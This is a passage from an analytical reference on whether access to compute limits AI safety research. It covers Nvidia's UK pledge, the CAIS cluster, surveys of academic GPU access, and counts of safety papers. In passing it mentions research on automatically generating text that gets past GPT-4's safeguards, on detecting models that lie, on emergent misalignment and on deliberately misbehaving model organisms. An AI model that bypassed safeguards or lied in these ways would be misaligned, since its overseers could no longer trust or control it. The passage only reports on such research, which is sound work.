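The topics include agent safety, the security of open models, robotics safety and defences against real-world threats, but it is less certain how much of the recipients' work will concern them. The wider aims of BOLD (British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery) include open models and cheaper ways to build AI, and Dean and Larsen would count much of that as capabilities research. BOLD plans to start with 12 fellows and 18 doctoral students, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI research lab* (2026). If BOLD got a third of the compute, a split that nobody has announced,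 each of those 30 people would have the equivalent of 32 GPUs all year. Their research would then probably be limited by the time they had to design experiments rather than by the number of GPUs.

When Nvidia made the announcement, it had not decided which cloud companies would take part or on what terms, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). A week later, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reported in Imperial's student newspaper that the college had given no details of the projects or departments that would benefit. The published accounts also do not explain how the three institutions will divide the hours, or whether researchers elsewhere in Britain can apply.

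### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

CAIS has run a much smaller scheme for longer. Its cluster has 256 A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a support team for users. It can supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, less than a tenth of what Nvidia's pledge would buy at $2 an hour, and the A100 is an older and slower chip.

The cluster is for machine learning safety research, and CAIS considers other subjects if the applicant can explain how they bear on safety. Access has been narrow. CAIS said on an application form that anyone could apply but that places were primarily for professors because capacity was limited, and a notice above the form said that applications were closed. By September 2025, CAIS's *Compute Cluster* invited new outside requests only from people who already had a Schmidt Sciences grant for AI safety, so in practice another funder made the first selection.

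At the end of 2024, CAIS counted about 350 researchers and 109 papers over the cluster's lifetime, with 77 of the papers from that year (*AISN #45*, 2024). The papers had been cited more than 4,000 times, an average of about 37 each, though a few famous ones probably account for many of the citations. One of the best known showed how to automatically generate text that gets past the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Others study whether models can forget dangerous knowledge, how to detect when a model is lying, or how models work internally. The list also includes work on Android malware, so CAIS interprets safety fairly broadly.

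If those 77 papers had used the entire cluster for all of 2024, they would have averaged about 29,000 GPU-hours each, less than the 35,000 an academic with four GPUs has in a year. This average is crude because some papers need a hundred times as much compute as others and CAIS staff also use the cluster. But it suggests the typical paper did not need a huge number of hours. The cluster may have been more useful for giving groups many connected GPUs for a few days, or for giving access to students who had no GPUs.

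### Did two well-known results need it?

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a language model trained on "A is B" does not learn that "B is A". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as a composer named Uriah Hawthorne. When the training text gave the description first, the model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time, but could give the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. GPT-4 showed a similar weakness with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but could name the child from the parent in only 33%. A safety tester who asks about a dangerous fact in one direction may therefore miss that a model knows it in the other.

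The paper acknowledges CAIS for hardware, but its main experiment ran on OpenAI's machines, using credits from OpenAI's programme for researchers. The CAIS hardware was presumably used for the experiments on Llama models with up to 30 billion parameters, which took few hours. If the 3,600 training examples averaged 40 tokens and each was used ten times, one training run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama would take about eight minutes on an A100 at 40% of its top speed.

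Memory was a bigger constraint. Ordinary fine-tuning needs around 16 bytes per parameter, or 480 gigabytes for the 30-billion-parameter Llama, and four 80-gigabyte GPUs have only 320. The cluster therefore made it easier to show that the effect was not limited to OpenAI's models, but the discovery did not depend on it. Two other researchers, Allen-Zhu and Li, published the same finding a few days later after training models from scratch, so the cluster can hardly have brought the discovery forward by much.

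Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland noticed the effect by chance while working on an earlier project about whether models can become aware of their own situation. CAIS lists a project by the eight people who wrote the paper on that earlier work, so the cluster probably supported both studies. Compute reserved for safety research can therefore lead to unplanned findings, at least when researchers are free to follow them up.

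The second result comes from interpretability. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Eric Todd, David Bau and colleagues studied how a model picks up a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, from a few examples. They found that a small number of the model's attention components carry a compact signal for the task. When they added this signal to the model's activity in unrelated text, the model performed the task there too. They thank CAIS for computing resources. But much of the work used GPT-J, which needs only about 12 gigabytes of memory, and the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, fits on two of the cluster's GPUs. A university group with four similar GPUs could have done the same work more slowly. Here the earlier gift of Google's chips to EleutherAI, which produced GPT-J, may have mattered more than the cluster.

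### Choosing projects and changing them

The arrangements differ in how much they leave to the researcher once the hours are available.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | How long access lasts | Changing the question midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR's general routes | Public funders, by merit and national priorities | 3, 6 or 12 months | Hours go to a described project |
| Alignment Project | AISI and reviewers; funders may also score | Set for each project | Payment depends on agreed milestones |
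| Nvidia's pledge | Not announced | Five years in all; no terms for single projects | Not announced |
| CAIS cluster | CAIS, recently from Schmidt Sciences grantees | No fixed term announced | Apparently fairly easy |

The last column matters most for chance discoveries, and it is the hardest to fill in from published rules. The Alignment Project's guidance does not forbid a team from changing its research question. But AISI checks at the end whether the team achieved "all agreed outcomes", so a team that abandons a milestone to pursue an unexpected result could have to wait for its money. A sympathetic research sponsor could easily approve the change, and the sponsors are alignment researchers who should recognize an interesting anomaly. Writing this permission into the agreement would still be better, because teams would not have to depend on a sympathetic sponsor.

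The Reversal Curse became a separate paper within months, which suggests that users of the CAIS cluster can pursue unexpected findings, though one example can't show that all of them can. A three-month allocation on Isambard-AI leaves little time for this. A researcher who notices something odd in the tenth week has about three weeks to investigate it before the hours expire.

### Protection from other uses

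The main argument for reserving compute for safety research is that commercial work can't crowd the research out. At OpenAI, managers could turn down the Superalignment team's requests when other teams wanted the same GPUs. CAIS has no customers waiting for its cluster, so a doctoral student can plan a year of experiments without worrying that a product launch will take the machines away. Reserved compute also helps researchers who would lose in open competition. A panel comparing an interpretability project with a cancer vaccine may well prefer the vaccine, even if the interpretability project needs only a hundredth of the compute hours.

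However, an earmark may not last if its owner's priorities change. Isambard-AI's grant named safety, but two years after the workshop slides, the largest open call did not list it as a priority. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* describes dedicated access for companies backed by Sovereign AI, a £500 million government programme. Industrial policy can therefore create competition for the machine's time even though nobody is selling it. Similarly, the innovation manager at McDonald's distiller kept losing his reserved hours to his old job. AISI's share may have protected safety research from this competition, but outsiders can't tell while the size of that share is unknown.

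The form of the gift also affects how well it keeps its value. If prices rise by 30%, £5 million in credits buys 23% fewer hours, but a cluster of 256 GPUs can still supply the same number. Over five years, though, a fixed cluster falls behind newer chips, while credits can pay for whatever is available.

### Unrecognized questions

Critics of earmarking can point out that a safety fund has to decide what counts as safety and will tend to choose questions people already recognize. A proposal for the grokking experiment would have looked weak under the Alignment Project's criteria, because the experiment had no obvious link to misaligned AI.

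An experiment this small arguably didn't need reserved compute. Researchers can pursue small oddities on whatever machines they have, and funds can concentrate on work too large for those machines. But this division leaves an unfashionable idea that needs 50,000 GPU-hours without a clear source of compute.

The Alignment Project has tried to recruit widely. Its guidance is open to people who have never considered alignment, and its 60 projects include work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science. This should widen the range of questions more than giving the same compute hours to established safety groups would. But applicants still had to promise clear outputs, so the fund is better at bringing in people new to alignment than at supporting work with no predictable result.

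The safety label can also cover too much. In 2024 CAIS's own researchers argued in a paper on "safetywashing" that scores on most safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capabilities, so some research that counts as safety may mostly reflect gains in those capabilities. A fund that reserves compute for safety without checking for this could be supporting capabilities research.

### Donors with an interest in the answer

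A company that gives compute or money may prefer some findings to others. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS are also funders. All four would benefit from research that makes AI easier to control, but they have less reason to welcome evidence that their products are unsafe. Each funder can score proposals by its own criteria, so these companies could influence which projects are chosen.

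OpenAI said its money would not influence the selection and would only let the fund support more teams that had already passed review, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. This is believable for the first round because OpenAI joined publicly on the day AISI announced the winners. Anthropic and AWS had been members since the launch, so the assurance doesn't cover them. With sixteen funders, no single company could easily control the selection, but several AI companies could dislike the same research question. AISI could test for this by publishing how often a funder's score changed a decision.

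The Reversal Curse is some evidence against the worry that companies will interfere with research that uses their donated compute. OpenAI's credits paid for experiments that revealed an embarrassing failure in GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the researchers published it anyway. A low-cost credit programme with many users probably gives a company little chance to interfere, but a large project that depends on one donor for five years would be more vulnerable.

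Nvidia's interest is different because it sells chips to almost every laboratory, so it has less at stake in whether one company's model looks worse than another's. But it would lose sales if governments restricted large training runs, and it gains if safety research comes to mean experiments that need many GPUs. It could therefore favour work on safeguards for powerful agents over work on whether to build them, without interfering in any single study. The universities could reduce this risk by choosing projects themselves and keeping the right to publish without Nvidia's approval. They can still ask for these terms while the arrangements remain open.

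## What counts of papers and surveys of researchers show

Grokking, EleutherAI's models, sparse autoencoders and emergent misalignment are well known because researchers found something. People rarely write up an experiment that ran for too long and showed nothing new, and unused GPUs produce no papers. OpenAI's 20% pledge, NAIRR, the British schemes and the CAIS cluster are less selective examples, but their successes are still easier to trace than their failures.

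Counting only the successful run makes a chance discovery look cheaper than it was. The run that revealed grokking may have cost about $250. Nobody knows how many similar runs researchers across the field left going by mistake, but if there were 1,000 and only one showed anything new, the discovery cost about $250,000 in total.

Published papers can understate the compute behind them. For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 229 first authors of papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. For 140 papers, they could compare the number of GPUs stated in the paper with the number the researcher gave them. In 46% of cases the researcher reported using more GPUs than the paper stated, and in 15% fewer. Respondents suggested that some of the extra use went on experiments they had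 left out of their papers.

Larger samples aren't limited to famous cases, but most cover AI research in general, and they still miss unpublished work.

### Which universities lost ground

In 2012 a neural network trained on GPUs won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and deep learning quickly became the main method in AI. Few researchers had expected this, so Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, treated it as a natural experiment. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, some on AI and others on subjects that deep learning had barely touched, such as software engineering. They used trends at the non-AI conferences to estimate how many AI papers each group would have published if deep learning had not taken off. The table shows how far the actual numbers differed from the estimates.

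| Group | Difference in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

The top universities gained almost as much as the companies, partly by working with them. Lower-ranked universities lost ground, so comparing "industry" with "academia" would hide much of the change.

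Ahmed and Wahed attribute the split partly to compute. But deep learning also made large datasets and experienced specialists more valuable, and companies had more of both. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom large firms hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. A department that lost its only deep learning expert would probably have published less even with plenty of GPUs.

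The gap between universities may still be growing. Allen and Taufer report that research spending at the 90th percentile of US computing departments with doctoral programmes rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the most recent year of data, while spending at the 25th percentile hardly changed. These figures cover all research costs, so they show a gap in wealth but don't measure access to GPUs.

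### From building models to studying them

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues examined who trains large models. From 650 notable models, they selected those in the top quarter for training compute among models of the same period. Academic teams produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s.

Later figures show a similar pattern, though they cover all notable models instead of the largest quarter. According to Allen and Taufer, companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and Epoch AI found none from academia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the companies' share above 90%.

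Academic teams also became less common in subjects that need a lot of compute. Besiroglu and colleagues looked for words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications from 25 branches of machine learning. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% increase in these words was associated with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers written only by academics. In language modelling the fall was 2.8%. The measure is crude because the list of words also included "size", "memory" and "days", but they report that the pattern held after reasonable changes to the list.

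Many academics turned to models that companies had already trained. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of papers studying it at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale in papers from 2022 to 2024, when Meta's open Llama models were the most widely used. Only 13% of the papers concerned pretraining, while 36% adapted an existing model and 49% studied models in use.

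Academics still write most of the papers. Hao and colleagues counted 4,851 with an academic as senior author and 1,425 with a company researcher. These counts include some papers that conferences had rejected. The compute divide has therefore mainly pushed academics out of building large models, but they still study them. For example, the groups that tested sparse autoencoders with Gemma Scope studied large models without building them.

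### What academics have to work with

The four-GPU figure used throughout this reference comes mainly from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academic AI researchers from 35 institutions, most of them doctoral students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some of the better equipped could use eight to sixteen. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their compute at three out of five or lower, and 41% could not run one job across several machines.

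The survey sample is small, and it may over-represent people with complaints because the 50 respondents came through social media, academic chat groups and word of mouth. But Hao and colleagues found the same median of four GPUs in accepted foundation model papers. The mean in those papers was 46 because a few projects used very large clusters.

In Khandelwal's survey, 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. This partly reflects a sensible choice to buy machines. A server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. A group that owns its server can also use it for unplanned experiments without paying by the hour, though its members may have to wait their turn. One respondent reported waits of two to three days.

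Four GPUs can do more than many academics assume. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated training times by timing short stretches of training and extrapolating to the full run. With carefully chosen settings, four A100s could train the one-billion-parameter Pythia model in 18 days, using less than half the GPU time of the original run. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would take an estimated 170 days. A pretraining test of emergent misalignment would require training two models of that size, which would take about 11 months instead of the almost two years suggested by Pythia's original GPU-hours.

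*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier survey, which received 312 responses from natural language processing researchers in July 2021. Of the 229 who said how many GPUs they could use, 15 had access to about 86% of the total. Those 15 had an average of roughly 640 GPUs each, compared with seven or eight for everyone else.

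Those 15 outliers help explain why Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant gap between industry and academia, even though people at large companies reported more GPUs. Most company researchers in the sample had fairly ordinary resources, and a few had far more. In Besiroglu's data on NeurIPS papers from 2021, teams with industry members reported hardware about five times as powerful, but only about 30% of those teams had better equipment than the best academic groups. A few very large clusters can create a big difference in averages even when typical researchers have similar machines.

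Lee also asked survey respondents how often they thought more compute would have led the community to value their work more, for example by accepting a rejected paper. About a third answered "often" or "always", a third "sometimes" and a third "rarely" or "never". Researchers at large companies were slightly less likely to think so. The answers concern reviewers' opinions, so they may partly reflect demands for bigger experiments rather than missed discoveries. In answer to a more direct question, 57% said they had been unable to run an important experiment in the past year because they lacked compute.

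### Better hardware and citations

In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether papers that used the most hardware also attracted most of the attention, as they should if compute largely determined which research mattered. They examined 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, of which 5,360 gave both the GPU model and the number of GPUs. For each of these, they multiplied the number of GPUs in the largest set-up by the chip's maximum speed.

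The median rose from about 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equivalent to four A100s. From 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most hardware each year had 84 to 90% of the reported capacity, but only 27 to 32% of the citations. If hardware had made no difference, they would have received about 20% of the citations, so these papers had a modest advantage.

Part of that advantage could come from the papers' subjects, since papers on large language models use more hardware and have also been fashionable. Chen and colleagues therefore compared papers from the same year and topic, and adjusted for conference and team size. Using ten times as much hardware was associated with a citation ranking 3.5 percentile points higher, but hardware explained less than half a per cent of the variation in this ranking. In a slightly smaller sample, the difference was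 3.1 points, or 2.7 after they also adjusted for measures such as the researchers' earlier citations and their institutions' visibility.

A percentile doesn't measure how far the most-cited papers are ahead of the others. When Chen and colleagues modelled the number of citations instead, ten times as much hardware was associated with 61% more citations. Both results can be true if the extra citations go mainly to a few very famous papers. This matters here because important discoveries are also rare. But people may cite a famous paper because they use the model it introduced, without learning anything surprising from it.

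This measure also misses the slack that led to the discovery of grokking, because a GPU that ran for five days counts the same as one that ran for an hour. In a sample of 240 papers that mentioned GPUs, Chen and colleagues found that only 38% gave any indication of how much computing the researchers had done. Work done on rented access to a company's model is even harder to count. The original emergent misalignment experiment, for example, would appear to need almost no hardware.

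### How many safety papers there are

Counts of safety research vary widely because people define it differently. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks new technologies, uses a deliberately broad definition. It estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a report that Stein-Perlman posted, covers only work on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. It found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024.

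The LessWrong post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers every paper at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers, or 4.2%, as safety research based on their titles and abstracts. Interpretability was the largest subject with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
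|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, two of the three conferences | 999 | 8.3% |

Much of the growth came from newcomers. In 2019, five of the nine papers were linked to a safety organization or funder on the post's list. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers that could be checked were. The number of papers grew tenfold between 2023 and 2026, but Hao and colleagues found that most foundation model projects steadily used one to eight GPUs from 2022 to 2024. Researchers therefore probably did not need large clusters to enter the field. However, newer GPUs are much faster, and the open models released over the same period made more experiments possible. The growth could also reflect the public interest that followed ChatGPT.

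These conference papers are an incomplete record of safety research because they leave out blog posts and company reports, where Conjecture's first results on sparse autoencoders and Anthropic's two large studies appeared. Only five of the 2,328 papers fell under "model organisms", the study of models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave, though this subject gets far more attention elsewhere.

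### Companies and universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading US universities. The universities produced 795 papers on safety and reliability, and the companies produced 383. Because the researchers chose which institutions to include, this ratio does not describe the whole field.

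They then divided credit for each paper among its writers' institutions, so if half the writers worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half a paper and half the citations. By this count, safety made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. The true gap may be larger, because the dataset lacked the citations for one OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000.

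Companies and universities also studied different questions. The companies' citations came mostly from alignment and from testing models, while academics did much more work on ethics and bias. After the same adjustment, academics had 53 papers that mentioned misinformation or related problems such as phishing, compared with eight from companies.

Compute could explain this, since testing a chatbot for bias takes far less of it than trying a new way to train one. Strauss and colleagues instead blame commercial incentives, arguing that companies have little reason to publicize harm from products they sell. They also point out that outsiders lack records of how people use deployed models. If they are right, giving universities more GPUs would not fill the gap in research on real-world harm, because academics would still lack the data.

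### What companies leave unpublished

A count of a company's papers doesn't reliably show how it divides its effort. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, January 2026) classified 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles. The share about safety had risen at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, but had fallen steadily at Anthropic, which surprised Finke because of the company's reputation for safety.

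Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that the count had missed many posts on Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and Finke agreed. They also objected, more fundamentally, that these companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so the count leaves out most of the work that safety competes with. DeepMind also publishes a lot of work on science, which lowers its safety share but doesn't show that it neglects safety in its language models.

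Suppose a lab completes 100 projects in a year, 10 of them on safety. If it publishes eight of the safety projects and nine of the other 90, safety accounts for 8 of 17 publications, or 47%. If it publishes 27 of the others the next year, the share falls to 8 of 35, or 23%, although the research has not changed. Finke suggested that the safety share of Anthropic's publications might have fallen for a similar reason, because people working on products such as its coding assistant may have started to publish more.

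The distortion can therefore overstate a company's current commitment to safety and understate its past commitment. Figures for staff or compute would be better measures, such as Anthropic's disclosure that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week.

### Compute, people and access come together

None of these studies isolates the effect of compute on safety research. Companies with the most GPUs also tend to have experienced researchers, specialist engineers and access to private models. Cunningham's move to Anthropic brought all of these at once, so comparing the earlier and later papers can't show which mattered most.

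Ahmed and Wahed come closest to a causal test, but they study the rise of deep learning, which changed demand for people and data as well as GPUs. The mouse agreements and satellite images described earlier give cleaner evidence about access to research tools, but neither concerns AI.

Existing grant programmes could provide a better test. NAIRR's first round had enough compute for only 35 of about 50 well-reviewed projects. The rest were probably almost as good, so someone could compare what the two groups went on to publish. The comparison would be imperfect because some projects that missed out may have found compute elsewhere, and few of the 50 concerned safety.

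The comparison also couldn't reveal much about major discoveries. If one project in 20 normally leads to an important finding, the 35 successful projects would produce fewer than two on average. Even if the extra compute doubled that rate, they would average three or four, and luck could easily explain the difference. The comparison would work better for common outcomes, such as how many papers each group wrote and whether its members changed subject.

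Britain's Alignment Project would allow a similar comparison among its shortlisted teams, all working on alignment. But it gave cash as well as compute, so the comparison would measure their combined effect. A funder could isolate the effect of compute by randomly assigning extra GPU-hours among teams it had already decided to support.

The rise of about 30% in GPU rental prices in 2026 could be another way to test whether compute limits safety research. It should have affected researchers who rent their GPUs much more than those who own them. If compute is a limit, renters should have cut back on large experiments while owners carried on as before. However, renters probably include more start-ups and independent researchers, whose funding may have changed that year for other reasons.

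### Mentors, ideas and staff

A rival view is that safety research lacks good ideas and experienced supervisors more than it lacks processors. Safety fellowships offer some evidence, because they supply both mentors and compute. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites estimates that selective full-time programmes accept about 3 to 10% of applicants. Anthropic's accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, or a little over 30 people.

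MATS pairs each fellow with a mentor for 12 weeks and provides $2,000 a week for compute. At $2 per GPU-hour, this buys 12,000 GPU-hours, enough to run about six GPUs for the whole programme. A MATS fellow therefore has somewhat more compute than a typical academic. Most rejected applicants could presumably rent a few GPUs themselves, but they couldn't easily hire a mentor from a major laboratory.

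The conference papers also suggest that mentoring matters. By the LessWrong post's count, MATS led 48 safety papers, more than any other organization, while Google DeepMind led 42. But DeepMind researchers appeared on 107 papers, so they contributed to at least 65 that other organizations led. MATS ranks first partly because a paper counts toward a fellowship's total even if it mentions the fellowship only in the acknowledgements, but counts toward a company's total only if the company's researchers led the work. Company researchers who helped with other organizations' papers may also have brought access to models or compute.

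Low acceptance rates are weaker evidence of a mentor shortage than they seem, because a programme may also turn people away for lack of money or office space, or because many applicants are not ready. MATS spends more on each fellow's compute than on the $1,250 weekly stipend, though it also pays for housing and meals. This suggests that its fellows have substantial use for GPUs.

Experienced staff are expensive compared with the hardware most academics use. MATS's longer residency pays at least $155,000 a year, enough to rent nearly nine GPUs for a year at $2 an hour each. Skill can replace some hardware. With ordinary settings, four A100s would take 41 days to train the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, but Khandelwal and colleagues cut this to 18 days without buying anything. Besiroglu and colleagues note that universities often lack engineers to run large clusters, so a gift of GPUs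 alone may not help much.

However, people can't always make up for a lack of compute, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found. Most of the language researchers in Lee's survey also had at least one important experiment they could not run.

Whether compute or mentorship is scarcer depends on the experiment. Suppose a researcher spends five days designing an experiment, then fine-tunes a 14-billion-parameter model to study emergent misalignment. The run takes about 20 minutes on one A100, so a second GPU would save her at most 10 minutes, while a mentor who spots a flaw in the design could save her the whole five days. But if she needs to train the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, going from four A100s to eight would cut the run from 18 days to 9.

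Fellowships could test this directly. A programme with 100 fellows could randomly choose half to receive twice the usual compute, and separately choose half to receive twice the usual time with a mentor. This would give four groups of about 25. One cohort might be too small for a firm answer, but MATS and similar programmes run at least once a year, so results from several cohorts could be combined.
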